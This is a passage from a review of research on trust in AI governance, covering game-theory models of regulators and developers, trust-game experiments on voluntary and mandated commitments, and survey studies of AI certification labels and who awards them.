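With these numbers, the two shares multiplied together must exceed one third. In the basic model they never stay that high, because a regulator gets the same funding whether or not it enforces the rules, so it saves money by doing nothing. A larger penalty makes no difference if nobody imposes it. All users adopt a careless product if it still leaves them better off than having none, and none adopt it if it harms them. Widespread use of a product is therefore poor evidence that its developer is careful or that regulation works.

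Alalawi and colleagues try two remedies. One is to pay regulators for catching careless developers. If the reward is 1.5 after the cost of imposing the penalty, and every user adopts the technology, enforcement is profitable for regulators only while more than a third of developers are careless. When too few are careless, regulators stop enforcing and carelessness returns. In some simulations this cycle continued indefinitely while users kept trusting. In others, users never adopted the technology.

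The other remedy is for users to adopt a system only if its regulator has a good record of enforcement. A regulator that doesn't enforce then receives no funding. When all developers comply and all users adopt, a regulator that enforces earns 3.5 and one that doesn't earns nothing, so enforcement continues even when no developer is breaking the rules. But if enforcement costs 5 instead of 0.5, a regulator loses money by enforcing even when every user adopts, and safe development isn't stable. Trust in regulation is therefore warranted in this model if the penalty exceeds the cost of compliance, users can tell which regulators enforce, and the funding that users' trust brings exceeds the cost of enforcement.

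Those conditions may be hard to meet. Alalawi and colleagues note that testing frontier models requires expensive computing power and scarce experts, and they recommend public investment in both. A state agency with a fixed budget doesn't lose money when users distrust it. An auditor that developers hire themselves, as in Illinois, might lose clients by being strict, unless those clients value its reputation.

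Users also need a source of information about regulators. Balabanova, Bashir and colleagues (2025), in *Media and responsible AI governance*, add journalists and other commentators, who can pay to investigate either developers or regulators, or save the money and risk being wrong. A reliable report on a developer lets the user avoid a careless product. If the report is on a regulator, the user learns only that somebody is enforcing the rules, and may still adopt a careless product, although its developer will be punished.

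### Trust as reduced checking

In these models, a user who adopts a system counts as trusting it. *Trust or Check?* (Bashir, Song and colleagues, 2026) separates adoption from trust, which it defines as reduced monitoring. A user who adopts a system but checks it every time therefore relies on it without trusting it. Researchers can measure this kind of trust by counting checks, but a user who is too busy to check would also count as trusting.

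In the simulations, a user and a developer interact for ten rounds. Some users always adopt the product and never check it, some never adopt, and others check every round and stop using the product once they find it unsafe. Two other types of user are adaptive. One checks every round until it has seen three careful rounds in a row, then checks only a quarter of the time. The other gives up on a developer after three careless rounds but still checks a quarter of the time in case the developer improves.

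A sale is worth 4 to the developer and care costs 0.5, so a careful developer earns 3.5 per round from any user who adopts. If the penalty for carelessness is only 0.1, a careless developer earns 3.9 per round from a user who never checks, but averages only 0.39 from a user who checks, because that user leaves after the first round. Users who check can therefore keep developers careful even when the penalty is trivial. But once every developer is careful, users lose something by checking and learn nothing new. They check less, and carelessness becomes more profitable again. A penalty of 1 makes care more profitable even with users who never check, because a careless developer would then earn only 3 per round from them.

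Universal adoption without checking, with every developer careful, is therefore stable only if

expected penalty > cost of compliance

The model penalises every careless sale, so the comparable figure under a real law is the fine multiplied by the chance of having to pay it. If the penalty is too low, the stable outcome is that most users adopt careless products when these still benefit them, and that none adopt when the products do harm. Even with a high enough penalty, non-adoption remains stable if careless products do harm, so users who start out distrustful may never discover that developers have become careful. The adaptive strategies make this less likely, and including them raised adoption at every checking cost that Bashir and colleagues simulated.

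The cost of checking mattered most when the penalty was low. With a penalty of 0.1 and a low checking cost, developers became careful. At a checking cost of 0.5, they alternated between care and carelessness, and at a cost of 1, they became careless and users stopped adopting. Bashir and colleagues also simulated users and developers who learned from their own experience instead of copying others. These developers stayed careful at a checking cost of 1, because enough users kept checking occasionally, but not at a cost of 2.

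A voluntary framework could help by making checks easier, for instance if the developer publishes its test results or gives outside evaluators access. It can't supply the penalty unless a law or contract backs it. Bashir and colleagues also take the penalty as given, so they don't address the problem of regulators who fail to act, which Alalawi and colleagues raise.

### Reputation without law

What happens if nobody imposes a penalty? Correia da Fonseca, Fernandes and colleagues (2025), in *Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?*, model developers who lose only customers when the media expose them. Of the models here, this comes closest to a purely voluntary framework, though developers in it make no promises. Users can always adopt, never adopt, follow a free media outlet that is right half the time, or pay for one that investigates and is right 90% of the time. In the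 main simulations, a sale brings the developer 0.4 and care costs it 0.1. Care pays if

share of users following the good outlet × (2 × accuracy − 1) × value of a sale > cost of care

At 90% accuracy, just over 31% of users must follow the good outlet. At 60% accuracy, care doesn't pay even if everybody follows it.

Here too, when most products are safe, users save money by adopting them without consulting the good outlet. Careless developers can then exploit these users until paying for information becomes worthwhile again. Correia da Fonseca and colleagues ran the model from more than a million starting mixes of strategies, and 38.6% of the runs ended with every developer careless and no user adopting. In a version with smaller populations and random experimentation, users and developers could recover from such a collapse.

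The average cooperation rate across all the starting mixes was 0.54. The measure counts any adoption as cooperation, so the rate would be 0.5 even if everybody used careless products. Publicity sometimes works. Correia da Fonseca and colleagues note that after the news site Vox exposed contract clauses that stopped departing OpenAI employees from criticising the company, OpenAI removed them. But they conclude that ensuring safety in all circumstances requires enforcement, mainly by governments. Their model leaves out harm to anyone except the user, and customers may have little reason to abandon a product that harms only other people.

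### From modelled incentives to real people

These models can show which incentives would be enough if the assumed payoffs were correct. Nobody estimated the payoffs from the accounts of real developers, so the thresholds aren't forecasts. The agreement among the evolutionary models is also weaker evidence than it may seem, because The Anh Han of Teesside University co-authored them all.

These models largely leave out the origin of a commitment. In *Trust or Check?*, a penalty of 1 has the same effect whether a legislature imposed it or the developer agreed to it in a contract. In the race that Han and colleagues model, a developer's choice to pledge does matter, but only because developers that refuse escape punishment. None of the models includes customers or regulators who judge whether a company's commitment is sincere. The review *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence*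 (2026) lists as open questions when users' trust slows or speeds up a risky race, and how public scandals change developers' incentives.

People may also respond to incentives less neatly than the models imply. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, paired participants in a race where careless development was again 1.5 times as fast. Participants who won or tied risked a setback, and the risk rose with how often they had chosen careless development, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%. They chose it about as often when the maximum was 60% as when it was 90%, and their general risk appetite didn't predict their choices.

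In exploratory analyses covering 338 participants, people were more likely to be careless after their opponent had been. Falling behind also tended to make them careless, though the size of this effect depended on what both players had just done. This fits Han and colleagues' assumption that developers respond to their rivals' actions. But when Fernández Domingos and Han fitted an evolutionary model to the choices, the best fit had β at 0.01, a value at which earnings hardly influence who copies whom. Participants could not make pledges, so the experiment can't show whether a pledge would have made either player more careful.

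## Laboratory experiments on chosen and imposed commitments

Unlike the AI race experiment, some laboratory experiments let players make commitments. The most useful ones change only who chooses a commitment or whether anyone enforces it, whereas real laws usually change other things at the same time. They also measure trust and trustworthiness separately, so they can show whether people trusted the partners who were trustworthy. None of them involves AI, and most of the participants were students playing for small sums.

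### The trust game

Most of these experiments build on the trust game, which Joyce Berg, John Dickhaut and Kevin McCabe introduced in 1995. An investor receives $10 and decides how much to send to a stranger, the trustee. The experimenter triples that amount, and the trustee decides how much to give back. If the investor sends everything, the trustee has $30 and can return half, leaving each with $15, or keep it all. A trustee who cares only about money keeps it all. An investor who expects this sends nothing, and the pair miss a joint gain of $20.

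The investor stands for any receiver, such as a customer or a regulator, and the trustee stands for the developer. The amount sent measures trust, and the share returned measures trustworthiness. *Satisfaction Guaranteed* (Andreoni, 2018) reviews earlier work and reports that many people send money and many trustees return some, but investors get back only about 90% of what they send. On average, then, investors lose a little money by trusting a stranger without any commitment.

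### Guarantees with and without enforcement

Andreoni called the players buyers and sellers and added a money-back guarantee. Each player started each round with 100 cents. A buyer who had a guarantee and disliked what the seller returned could ask for a refund, which put both players back at 100. The 160 students, 40 in each of four conditions, played ten rounds, each with a different partner.

In one condition, no seller could offer a guarantee. In another, every seller had to offer one and the computer enforced it. In the remaining two, sellers chose whether to offer one. The computer enforced the guarantee in one of these, but in the other, sellers could offer a guarantee and still refuse the refund. The table gives average amounts in cents per round.

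| Guarantee | Buyers passed | Sellers returned | Buyers earned |
|---|---|---|---|
| None possible | 45 | 41 | 96 |
| Compulsory and enforced | 72 | 113 | 138 |
| Optional and enforced: seller offered it | 82 | 110 | 131 |
| Optional and enforced: seller declined | 15 | 2 | 86 |
| Optional and unenforced: seller offered it | 56 | 73 | 118 |
| Optional and unenforced: seller declined | 27 | 14 | 88 |

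The computer enforced both the compulsory guarantee and the optional enforced one perfectly, so they differed only in whether the seller had a choice. Buyers passed 82 cents to sellers who chose the guarantee and 72 to those who had to give it, but this difference was at most marginally significant. Buyers had little reason to care why a seller offered a refund when the refund was certain. Sellers who chose the guarantee were also no more generous than those who had to give it.

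When the enforced guarantee was optional, a seller's refusal to offer it was informative, since sellers who declined returned almost nothing. Buyers passed them very little. Most sellers learned to offer the guarantee, and did so 85% of the time in the last five rounds. Overall, buyers still passed more when it was compulsory, an average of 72 cents compared with 64 cents when it was optional, including what they passed to sellers who declined.

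The results for the unenforced guarantee look contradictory. Sellers who offered it returned about 1.3 times what buyers had passed them, the same as sellers who had volunteered for an enforced guarantee. Sellers returned 0.9 times what they received without any guarantee and 1.6 times under the compulsory one. Yet buyers passed sellers who offered the unenforced guarantee only 56 cents, which wasn't significantly more than they passed when no guarantee was possible. And when buyers asked for refunds, these sellers honoured only 7 of 40 requests.

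All three can be true because few buyers needed a refund. Buyers requested refunds in a quarter of the rounds in which a seller had offered a guarantee, usually because the seller had given them a poor return. Generous sellers seldom faced a request. The 17% therefore applies to sellers who had already treated their buyers badly, and is little evidence about the rest.

Andreoni worked out what a buyer could expect from passing all 100 cents to any seller who offered the unenforced guarantee, and asking for a refund whenever the deal lost money:

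| Outcome | Chance | Buyer ends with |
|---|---|---|
| Seller returns a profit | 82% | 147 on average |
| Seller returns too little but refunds | 3% | 100 |
| Seller returns too little and refuses | 15% | 32 |

The average is 128, compared with 100 for a buyer who keeps the money, so buyers would have gained by trusting more. But they had about a one in seven chance of losing most of their money, and they could learn only from their own ten rounds. The unenforced guarantee was a good sign that a seller would be generous, but it gave buyers very little protection if the seller wasn't, and they may have judged it mainly on that protection.

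Who chose to promise explains part of the sellers' generosity. Two sellers never offered the unenforced guarantee. Buyers passed them money in 11 rounds, and they returned some in only one. Andreoni calls them "honest thieves", who may have been willing to keep the money but not to lie about it. Making a promise may also have made sellers feel obliged to be generous. He didn't run a condition in which every seller had to offer a guarantee but could refuse to honour it, which would have helped separate these two explanations. The promise also seemed to become less informative over time, as less generous sellers learned that offering one brought in more money.

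Such guarantees are a mixed form in American law, because shops choose whether to advertise "satisfaction guaranteed" but must give full refunds if they do, under the Magnuson-Moss Warranty Act of 1975. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, ordered QT Inc. to hand over $22.5 million in profits and pay up to $87 million in refunds after it broke such a promise over a bracelet. However, Andreoni points out that customers who spend small sums online may not bother to complain. The guarantee is then legally enforceable but works more like the unenforced one.

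### Deposits chosen and imposed

Bracht and Feltovich (2007) test the effect of a commitment's origin more directly in *Efficiency in the trust game*, a working paper published in a journal in 2008. Their 288 participants played a simpler version of the game. The investor could invest both of their 2 points or neither. An investment grew to 8 points, which the trustee either split equally with the investor or kept.

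Before the investor decided, the trustee could put down a deposit, and lost it if they kept everything. A deposit of 6 made betrayal unprofitable, because a trustee who kept everything ended up with 2 instead of the 4 from splitting. A deposit of 3 was too small, since the trustee still ended up with 5. In some sessions trustees chose the deposit, and in others the computer imposed one at random. The investor saw the deposit in both cases.

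| Deposit | Origin | Rounds in which investors invested | Investments that trustees split |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | Chosen | 92% | 97% |
| 6 | Imposed | 100% | 95% |
| 3, the largest available | Chosen | 59% | 39% |
| 3, the largest available | Imposed | 59% | 43% |
| None possible | Neither | 40% | 41% |

A chosen deposit had nearly the same effect on both players as an imposed one of the same size. The size of the penalty mattered far more. When a deposit of 6 was available, trustees chose it in 76% of rounds, so most were willing to bind themselves if it won them an investment.

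Bracht and Feltovich warn that their tests may have been too weak to detect a difference between chosen and imposed deposits, and investors did respond differently to the two in some of the earlier rounds. At first, investors seem to have read a voluntary deposit of 3 as a sign of good intentions, although trustees who chose it were no more likely to split than trustees who had it imposed on them. By the end, investors had mostly learned to ignore whether the deposit was voluntary.

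These investors trusted a weak commitment too much, whereas Andreoni's buyers trusted an unenforced promise too little. Investing is profitable only if trustees split at least half the time. After a deposit of 3, only about four in ten did, yet investors invested in 59% of rounds. A small deposit may create less sense of obligation than a promise, because a trustee who forfeits it has merely paid a penalty, while a seller who refuses a promised refund has broken his word. Neither experiment tested this explanation.

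Investors also judged a deposit against the other deposits possible. An imposed deposit of 3 attracted investment in 59% of rounds when it was the largest available, but in only 32% when the computer sometimes imposed 6. Trustees had no say in either case, and their behaviour differed much less (43% and 35% split, respectively). If this carries over to AI, a developer's voluntary framework might lose credibility when a stronger law covers the developer's rivals, even if the framework and the developer's behaviour stay the same.

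### Minimum standards

Rietz, Schniter and colleagues (2017) studied mandated minimum returns in *Trust, Reciprocity and Rules*. Eighty-nine pairs, mostly students, played the standard trust game once, with $10 for each investor. The trustee had to return at least 0%, 10%, 20% or 30% of the tripled amount, depending on the group. An investor needs a third of that amount back to break even. The table shows medians.

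| Minimum return | Pairs | Amount sent | Share returned | Share above the minimum | Investor's profit on the amount sent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21 | $4.50 | 35% | 35% | 5% |
| 10% | 24 | $3.88 | 10% | 0% | −70% |
| 20% | 20 | $5.00 | 27.5% | 7.5% | −18% |
| 30% | 24 | $10.00 | 36% | 6% | 9% |

Under the 10% rule, the typical trustee returned exactly the minimum. The share of trustees who gave back no more than they had to rose from 17% without a rule to 57% with it. Rietz and colleagues suggest that people may assume a required minimum is good enough, because otherwise it would have been set higher. A developer could reason the same way about a law that requires only a few basic tests, and drop the extra tests it used to run.

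The 30% rule was the only one that left investors clearly better off. It guaranteed them $9 back for every $10 they sent, so most sent everything, and their average result improved from a 14% loss to a 15% profit. The rule helped mainly by preventing large losses. Only half of investors under the rule made any profit, compared with 57% of those who invested without a rule.

Rietz and colleagues conclude that trust never recovered under any of the rules, but this depends on how they measured it. They counted only the money an investor could lose:

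money at risk = amount sent × (1 − 3 × minimum return)

Without a rule, an investor who sends $10 risks all of it. Under the 30% rule, the same investor risks $1, which is the most anyone can risk. Median money at risk therefore fell from $4.50 to $1, although the median investor sent more than twice as much. Money at risk is a defensible measure of trust, because people who are protected against loss don't need to trust anyone. But a low figure could mean either that investors have lost faith in trustees or that they still trust them and no longer need to.

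Their measure of reciprocity, the share returned above the minimum, has a similar problem. A trustee who would have returned 35% anyway scores 35 without a rule and 5 under the 30% rule. The fall in the total share returned under the 10% rule is better evidence, because trustees could still return as much as they would have without a rule. The median fell from 35% to 10%, but the average fell only from 29% to 22%. With only about 20 pairs in each group and one decision per person, the true effect could be quite different from either figure.

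### When weak rules crowd out trust

Economists say that a rule crowds out trust or trustworthiness when it weakens people's existing willingness to cooperate. To study this, Iris Bohnet, Bruno Frey and Steffen Huck (2001), in *More Order with Less Law*, varied the probability that a breach of contract would be punished. People kept their contracts when enforcement was strong or weak, but not when it was medium. They argue that when enforcement is weak, people deal only with partners they believe to be honest, so honesty is profitable. When enforcement is medium, people are willing to deal with anyone because they have a fair chance of compensation, so dishonest partners do well.

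Other experiments give less support to this pattern. In Andreoni's experiment, an unenforced guarantee produced no significant improvement over having no guarantee, though it might have been expected to do well if no enforcement were better than half-hearted enforcement. Bracht and Feltovich found some crowding out when a deposit was possible but the trustee had none, but greater cooperation after a deposit of 3 roughly offset it, and most signs of it faded over the ten rounds. The experiment by Rietz and colleagues had only one round, so it couldn't show whether trustees would have returned to their old habits.

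"Weak" also meant something different in each case. Bohnet, Frey and Huck varied the probability of a penalty. The deposit of 3 was a certain penalty, but too small to deter betrayal. The 10% rule was impossible to break but required very little. Only the 10% rule specified how much was enough, which may be why it had the most visible effect on the typical trustee. If this carries over to AI law, a low standard and a poorly enforced one could do different kinds of harm.

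Who imposes a rule may matter as well. Rietz and colleagues review three earlier experiments on this. In *Detrimental Effects of Sanctions on Human Altruism* (2003), Ernst Fehr and Bettina Rockenbach let investors threaten trustees with a fine for returning less than the investor wanted, and trustees who faced a fine returned less. In *The Hidden Costs of Control* (2006), Armin Falk and Michael Kosfeld found that people did less for someone who set them a minimum, but not when the same kind of minimum came from outside the relationship. This implies that people resent being distrusted by their partner and a neutral rule avoids the problem.

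But Daniel Houser and colleagues, in *When Punishment Fails* (2008), got similar results whether the investor or a random process imposed the fine, so the incentive seemed to matter more than the distrust behind it. The 10% rule also came from outside the relationship, and trustees still returned less. The evidence from these studies is therefore mixed on whether an impersonal law would avoid the resentment that demands from a customer or investor might cause.

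In two laboratory studies reported in *The Effects of Contracts on Interpersonal Trust* (2002), Deepak Malhotra and Keith Murnighan found that binding contracts produced cooperation, but people attributed their partner's cooperation to the contract rather than to the partner's character. When the contracts were no longer available, trust dropped. Non-binding contracts produced less cooperation at first but did less damage to trust later, because people gave their partners credit for cooperating. This fits the prediction from signalling theory that compliance with a mandate doesn't reveal who would have behaved well without it.

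These findings are compatible with Bracht and Feltovich's because the two experiments measured trust at different times. An investor who can see a large deposit doesn't need to know the trustee's character, so it makes no difference who chose the deposit. Once the deposit is gone, the investor needs to know that character, as customers of an AI developer would if a safety law were repealed.

### Certification that makes mistakes

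All the enforcement in these games relied on accurate information. *Noisy Certification in a Duopolistic Setting with Loss-Averse Buyers* (Shapiro and Vu, 2025) included an outside check that could be wrong. Two competing sellers each knew the quality of their own product, but buyers didn't. Depending on the treatment, sellers had no certification available, or could pay for a certificate that was either accurate or sometimes random. They saw the result before deciding whether to disclose it, and then set their prices.

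Sellers earned more when certification was inaccurate. The gain was modest when quality ranged from 50 to 100 and sizeable when it ranged from 80 to 100. Sellers earned less with accurate certification partly because they bought too many certificates, but the difference remained when Shapiro and Vu excluded the cost of certification. Sellers with inaccurate certificates also charged the highest prices and took the largest share of the gains from trade.

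An example shows why errors can help sellers. Suppose two products both have a quality of 90. Accurate certificates show buyers that they are identical, and the sellers undercut each other until neither makes a profit. Now suppose that qualities range evenly from 80 to 100, that every seller discloses a certificate, and that one certificate in five is drawn at random. If one seller happens to get a 95 and the other an 85, buyers should estimate the qualities at 94 and 86:

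0.8 × 95 + 0.2 × 90 = 94

0.8 × 85 + 0.2 × 90 = 86

The seller with the better certificate can charge 8 more than its rival for an identical product. Errors also hurt sellers by hiding real differences in quality. In the theory, this harm always outweighs the benefit if buyers care only about average quality, but the benefit can be greater if buyers particularly dislike getting less than they expected.

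Every treatment in this experiment let sellers choose whether to seek certification, so the results can't show whether a compulsory certificate would earn more trust. They do give a reason to be cautious about letting the industry design audits, because developers with similar safety records could earn more from a scheme that ranks them partly by luck than from one that shows how alike they are.

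### From students to companies and regulators

The small stakes may be the least serious objection to applying these results to companies. Andreoni's participants earned an average of $15 and Bracht and Feltovich's about £10. But Bracht and Feltovich cite trust games played for half a day's wages in Zimbabwe and, in another study, for two weeks' income. Both studies found the same broad pattern of partial trust and partial repayment.

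The setting probably matters more. Andreoni reports that as the economist John List moved a related game from the laboratory towards a real market in several steps, players became less generous with each one. Sellers who made unenforced promises might therefore be less generous in real trade. Even in the laboratory, promises didn't consistently go with generosity. In *Measuring Trust* (2000), Edward Glaeser and colleagues let players promise to return at least as much as they had received, and the promise had little effect on what they gave back.

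Companies differ from students in ways that could shift the results in either direction. A student who breaks a promise may feel guilty, but a company's promise goes through boards and lawyers, and the executive who made it may have left by the time keeping it becomes expensive. But a company also has a name and a history, whereas these players were anonymous and usually met only once. Andreoni describes a later experiment by Bracht and Feltovich in which letting buyers see a seller's past behavior had a strong positive effect, while letting sellers send unenforced messages had none. A developer's record may therefore earn more trust than its stated policy.

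An investor in the trust game also finds out immediately how much the trustee has returned. Customers of an AI developer may never learn that it skipped a safety test, so the learning that made Bracht and Feltovich's investors wary of small deposits could be much slower in a real market, or might not happen.

These experiments represent regulators less well than other receivers. An investor can only decide how much to risk, and loses only his own money if he is wrong. No player in these games has a regulator's powers or its responsibility for other people.

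In *The Hidden Costs and Returns of Incentives* (2004), Ernst Fehr and John List had chief executives and students play a trust game in which the investor could threaten to fine the trustee. The executives were more trusting and more trustworthy than the students. In both groups, trustees became less trustworthy when the investor threatened the fine, and more trustworthy when the investor could have threatened it but chose not to. If regulators and developers respond similarly, a regulator might get more cooperation by keeping a penalty in reserve than by threatening it from the start. But the executives were playing as individuals with their own money, and a developer under pressure from rivals might treat the same restraint as permission to cut corners on safety.

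## How customers and the public respond

Players in the trust games could lose money by trusting the wrong partner, but research on customers of AI products relies mostly on questionnaires, which measure several different things. A job applicant may want the government to write the rules for hiring software and still distrust software that obeys them. She may also use it anyway if the employer offers no other way to apply. Evidence that people prefer government rules therefore doesn't show that the rules make them trust a product more, and evidence of either preference or trust doesn't show that they will use it more.

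### Telling customers about the law

*Lending Legitimacy to Corporate Digital Responsibility* (Yoganathan, Osburg and Janakiraman, 2025) comes closest to comparing self-regulation with mandated rules from a customer's point of view. In its four studies, survey data from several countries and an experiment with Facebook advertisements showed that people who are more concerned about AI more strongly prefer government regulation to self-regulation by companies.

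Researchers built a customer-service chatbot and had participants interact with it to test whether regulation changes how people treat a product. Participants who were more concerned about AI were less willing to share data. This effect was weaker when the company signalled that it complied with the EU's AI Act, and the signal also made participants feel less vulnerable.

The signal could weaken the effect of concern on willingness to share data either by reassuring worried people or by making unconcerned people warier. Suppose willingness runs from 0 to 100, and that without the signal, unconcerned people score 70 and very concerned people score 40. The gap would halve if the signal raised the concerned group's score to 55, or if it lowered the unconcerned group's score to 55, perhaps because talk of regulation reminded them of dangers. The drop in perceived vulnerability makes reassurance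 the likelier explanation. Even so, a weaker effect of concern doesn't necessarily mean that people share more data overall.

Yoganathan and colleagues also set out to test signals of corporate digital responsibility, meaning a company's own programme for using technology responsibly. They say the compliance signal softened the effect of concern, and they advise companies to voluntarily and explicitly build government rules into such programmes rather than present them solely as self-regulation.

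This supports the view that a mandated rule can reassure customers, but it doesn't show that they are reassured because the rule is compulsory. A customer who reads that a company complies with the AI Act learns that someone other than the company set the standard, and may also assume that an authority checks compliance and fines offenders. Any of these could explain the result. The customer also has only the company's word that it complies, and a careless company could make the same claim at no risk unless someone caught it lying. Most customers also can't tell whether the Act applies to a particular chatbot. If a company outside the Act's scope chose to follow it and told customers that it complies, they might wrongly assume that the law requires it to.

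The preference for government regulation also differed among the nine countries surveyed. It was stronger in materialist cultures, where people put economic and physical security ahead of self-expression, and in countries with high-quality regulation and heavy use of technology. It was weaker where the rule of law was strong, perhaps because people who can rely on courts and contracts feel less need for special rules on AI. But with only nine countries, it is hard to separate the effects of four national characteristics, and one or two unusual countries could produce such a pattern.

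### What a certification label adds

A certification label lets customers see that a product has met certain criteria without reading an audit report. In *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI*, Scharowski, Benk and colleagues (2023) tested a real one, the Digital Trust Label of the Swiss Digital Initiative, a non-profit foundation. Companies apply for it voluntarily. Outside auditors check the service against 35 criteria covering security, data protection, reliability and fair treatment of users, and a committee of auditing experts reviews their report. The label lasts three years, with two audits in that time. It therefore combines a voluntary commitment with outside checking, and a company that fails the audit faces no legal penalty.

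The researchers surveyed 302 Swiss adults who matched the population in age and gender. Each chose one high-stakes use of AI (medical diagnosis, hiring or loan approval) and one low-stakes use (music recommendations, route planning or price comparison). They rated from 0 to 100 how much they would trust the AI and how willing they would be to use it. After learning about the label, they rated the same AI again, assuming it had one.

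| Rating | Average before the label | Average rise with the label |
|---|---|---|
| Trust, high stakes | 49.4 | 9.1 |
| Willingness to use, high stakes | 52.9 | 8.4 |
| Trust, low stakes | 66.7 | 6.6 |
| Willingness to use, low stakes | 71.5 | 4.6 |

The label raised trust most in high-stakes uses, where people trusted AI least, but they still trusted a labelled AI in a high-stakes use (58.5) less than an unlabelled one in a low-stakes use. The change in high-stakes trust also varied widely. Its standard deviation was 18 points, twice the average rise, so the label must have left many people's trust unchanged.

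The study had no control group, and participants rated the same AI twice, with an explanation of the label in between. They could easily have guessed what answer the researchers expected, which might account for part of the rise. The foundation that owns the label contributed 2,500 Swiss francs towards the cost of the sample, though the researchers say they worked independently of it.

Interviews with 12 people by the same researchers give a reason to doubt that the label should have reassured people, which the survey can't test. Eleven of the 12 understood "security" much as the label defines it, but only two did so for "fair user interaction", which requires, among other things, that a service doesn't use data to discriminate on price. Some interviewees also pointed out that the label didn't cover how often the AI was right, and worried that the label could encourage "blind trust". A person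 who sees it on a diagnostic tool may well conclude that the tool's diagnoses are accurate, which the auditors never tested. In the survey, only 55% agreed that the label addressed their concerns about AI.

De Almeida, Glaum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Black Boxes*, used separate groups, so nobody rated the same system both with and without a label. In their first experiment, 128 people imagined applying for a job at a company that used an AI system called MyJob to evaluate applications, and half of them saw a certification label. Those who saw it had more trust in the system's competence and in its goodwill and honesty, and a stronger intention to use systems like it.

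The second experiment, with 232 people, added a more detailed label that listed the European Commission expert group's seven requirements for trustworthy AI. On a scale from 1 to 7, this label raised belief in the system's competence by 0.55 points more than the simple label did, and belief in its goodwill by 0.41 points more. The system was otherwise the same. A longer label may help people understand what the auditors examined, but a company could print the same seven requirements on its own label without meeting them.

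The studies used different scales, so the next table shows each rise in willingness or intention to use as a percentage of the full scale.

| Participants | Comparison | Rise with the label, as a share of the scale |
|---|---|---|
| 302 in Switzerland | Same people before and after, high stakes | 8% |
| 302 in Switzerland | Same people before and after, low stakes | 5% |
| 128, mostly in Germany | Separate groups, simple label | 18% |
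| 232, mostly in Germany | Separate groups, simple label | 37% |
| 232, mostly in Germany | Separate groups, detailed label | 41% |
| 846, mostly in the UK | Separate groups, detailed label | 11% |

The largest effects came from convenience samples that the researchers recruited through social media and direct messages, where the average age was 28. Effects were much smaller in the Swiss survey and the third experiment, whose participants were chosen to resemble the national population. A rise of 5% to 11% is therefore a better guess for the general public than 40%, though it is still based on what people say about imaginary products.

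### The effect on products without a label

The third experiment also tested how a label affects competing systems. Each of the 846 participants rated two fictional AI systems. Some rated systems that evaluated applications, one for jobs and one for university places, while others rated systems that recommended music and television series. One group saw the detailed label on one of its two systems, and a comparison group saw no labels. The table gives average ratings on a scale from 1 to 7.

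| Rating | Group shown a label: system with it | Group shown a label: system without it | Group shown no label: same two systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief in competence | 5.06 | 3.92 | 4.27 and 4.21 |
| Belief in goodwill and honesty | 4.69 | 3.53 | 3.75 and 3.66 |
| Intention to use | 4.04 | 3.03 | 3.40 and 3.32 |

In the group that saw a label, intention to use was a full point higher for the labelled system than for the unlabelled one. Compared with the group that saw no label, intention to use was about 0.6 higher for the labelled system and about 0.3 lower for the unlabelled one. The rest of the gap is a small difference between the two systems that existed without any label. The unlabelled system's loss was statistically significant for competence and intention to use but not for goodwill.

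A label can therefore reduce customers' trust in competitors that lack one. This is useful if those competitors are careless, but a careful small company may lack a label because it can't afford an audit or because an auditor hasn't reached it yet. Customers would then trust it less for no good reason. Bracht and Feltovich saw something similar in the laboratory, where investors thought less of a small deposit once larger ones were possible.

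These effects were probably stronger because every system without a label came with a statement that it had not received one. Companies don't normally advertise this, and as Scharowski and colleagues note, customers can't tell whether a product without a voluntary label failed an audit or was never audited. The experiment is closer to a market where the law requires every seller to disclose its certification status. If labels were voluntary, many customers might not notice that one was missing.

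The experiments gave conflicting results on whether labels matter more when the stakes are high. In the Swiss survey, ratings rose more for high-stakes uses, but people had already rated the low-stakes uses highly, which left less room for improvement. In the third experiment by de Almeida and colleagues, participants clearly regarded the application systems as more consequential than the recommendation systems, but the label had about the same effect on both.

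In all three experiments, the label no longer had a significant effect on intention to use once the analysis accounted for trust. De Almeida and colleagues conclude that labels increase acceptance of AI by increasing trust. That is plausible, but the researchers controlled only the label and measured trust and intention on the same questionnaire. Someone who liked the idea of MyJob might have rated both highly. "Intention to use" is also an odd measure for hiring software, since the employer usually decides whether an applicant has to deal with it.

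### Who awards the label

These label experiments compare an audited product with one that has no label, or with one described without any mention of certification. None included a label that the company had awarded itself, so they can't show how much of the extra trust comes from the outside audit rather than from having a label.

*A consumer perspective of AI certification*, by Blösser and Weihrauch, gives a partial answer by comparing how much people approve of different certifiers. A representative sample of 404 people in the UK each read about one certifier, which was either a government institution, a non-governmental organisation (NGO), a commercial third party or the company itself. In every case, the certifier would test AI decisions against the same international standards from the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries. Participants then rated their approval of that certifier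 for eight uses of AI, such as allocating social housing, reading medical scans and pricing insurance.

On a scale from 1 to 7, average approval was 4.79 for the government, 4.47 for the NGO, 4.19 for the commercial third party and 4.17 for the company's own declaration. The government's score was significantly higher than those of the commercial third party and the company, but not the NGO's. The government led in health and public safety, but the certifiers didn't differ significantly in finance and social services.

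The near tie between the commercial certifier and self-declaration is surprising, because only the certifier involves outside checking. Blösser and Weihrauch suggest that participants may not have understood the difference, or may have assumed that a company declaring its own compliance has an internal ethics board. People may also distrust anyone who profits from the result. The tie could also be partly chance, since with about 100 people in each group, the true difference might be as much as half a point in either direction.

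If the result is right, it matters for laws such as Illinois' SB 315, which requires audits but lets developers hire the auditor. The audits might make developers more careful without reassuring the public much, because people may trust a hired auditor little more than the company itself. A law that had a public body publish or endorse the audit results might earn more trust, even if the same firm did the work. Nobody has tested this, and people can approve of a certifier without trusting the product it certifies.

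People seem to distinguish more between certifiers when they compare them side by side. In a pilot where 302 people each rated all the certifiers, the preference for government and NGOs over commercial certifiers and companies was stronger. But the pilot also named the accounting firm KPMG as an example of a commercial certifier and used a less balanced sample, which may be why its results differed. It included an option with no certification, which generally had low approval.

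Scharowski and colleagues asked their Swiss respondents, in an open question, who should award a label. About 49% named the government, 37% an NGO and only 5% a company. Yet the label that had just raised these respondents' trust came from a private foundation, and companies applied for it voluntarily. People can evidently prefer a public certifier and still respond to a private one when it is the one available.

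Trust in government also depends on what the government is doing. Blösser and Weihrauch cite a survey of 2,000 Americans by Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe (2019) in which government was among the institutions least trusted to develop AI. People who don't want a government to build an AI system may still want it to inspect one. Blösser and Weihrauch chose the UK partly because trust in government there was low by European standards, which makes the government's first place more convincing.

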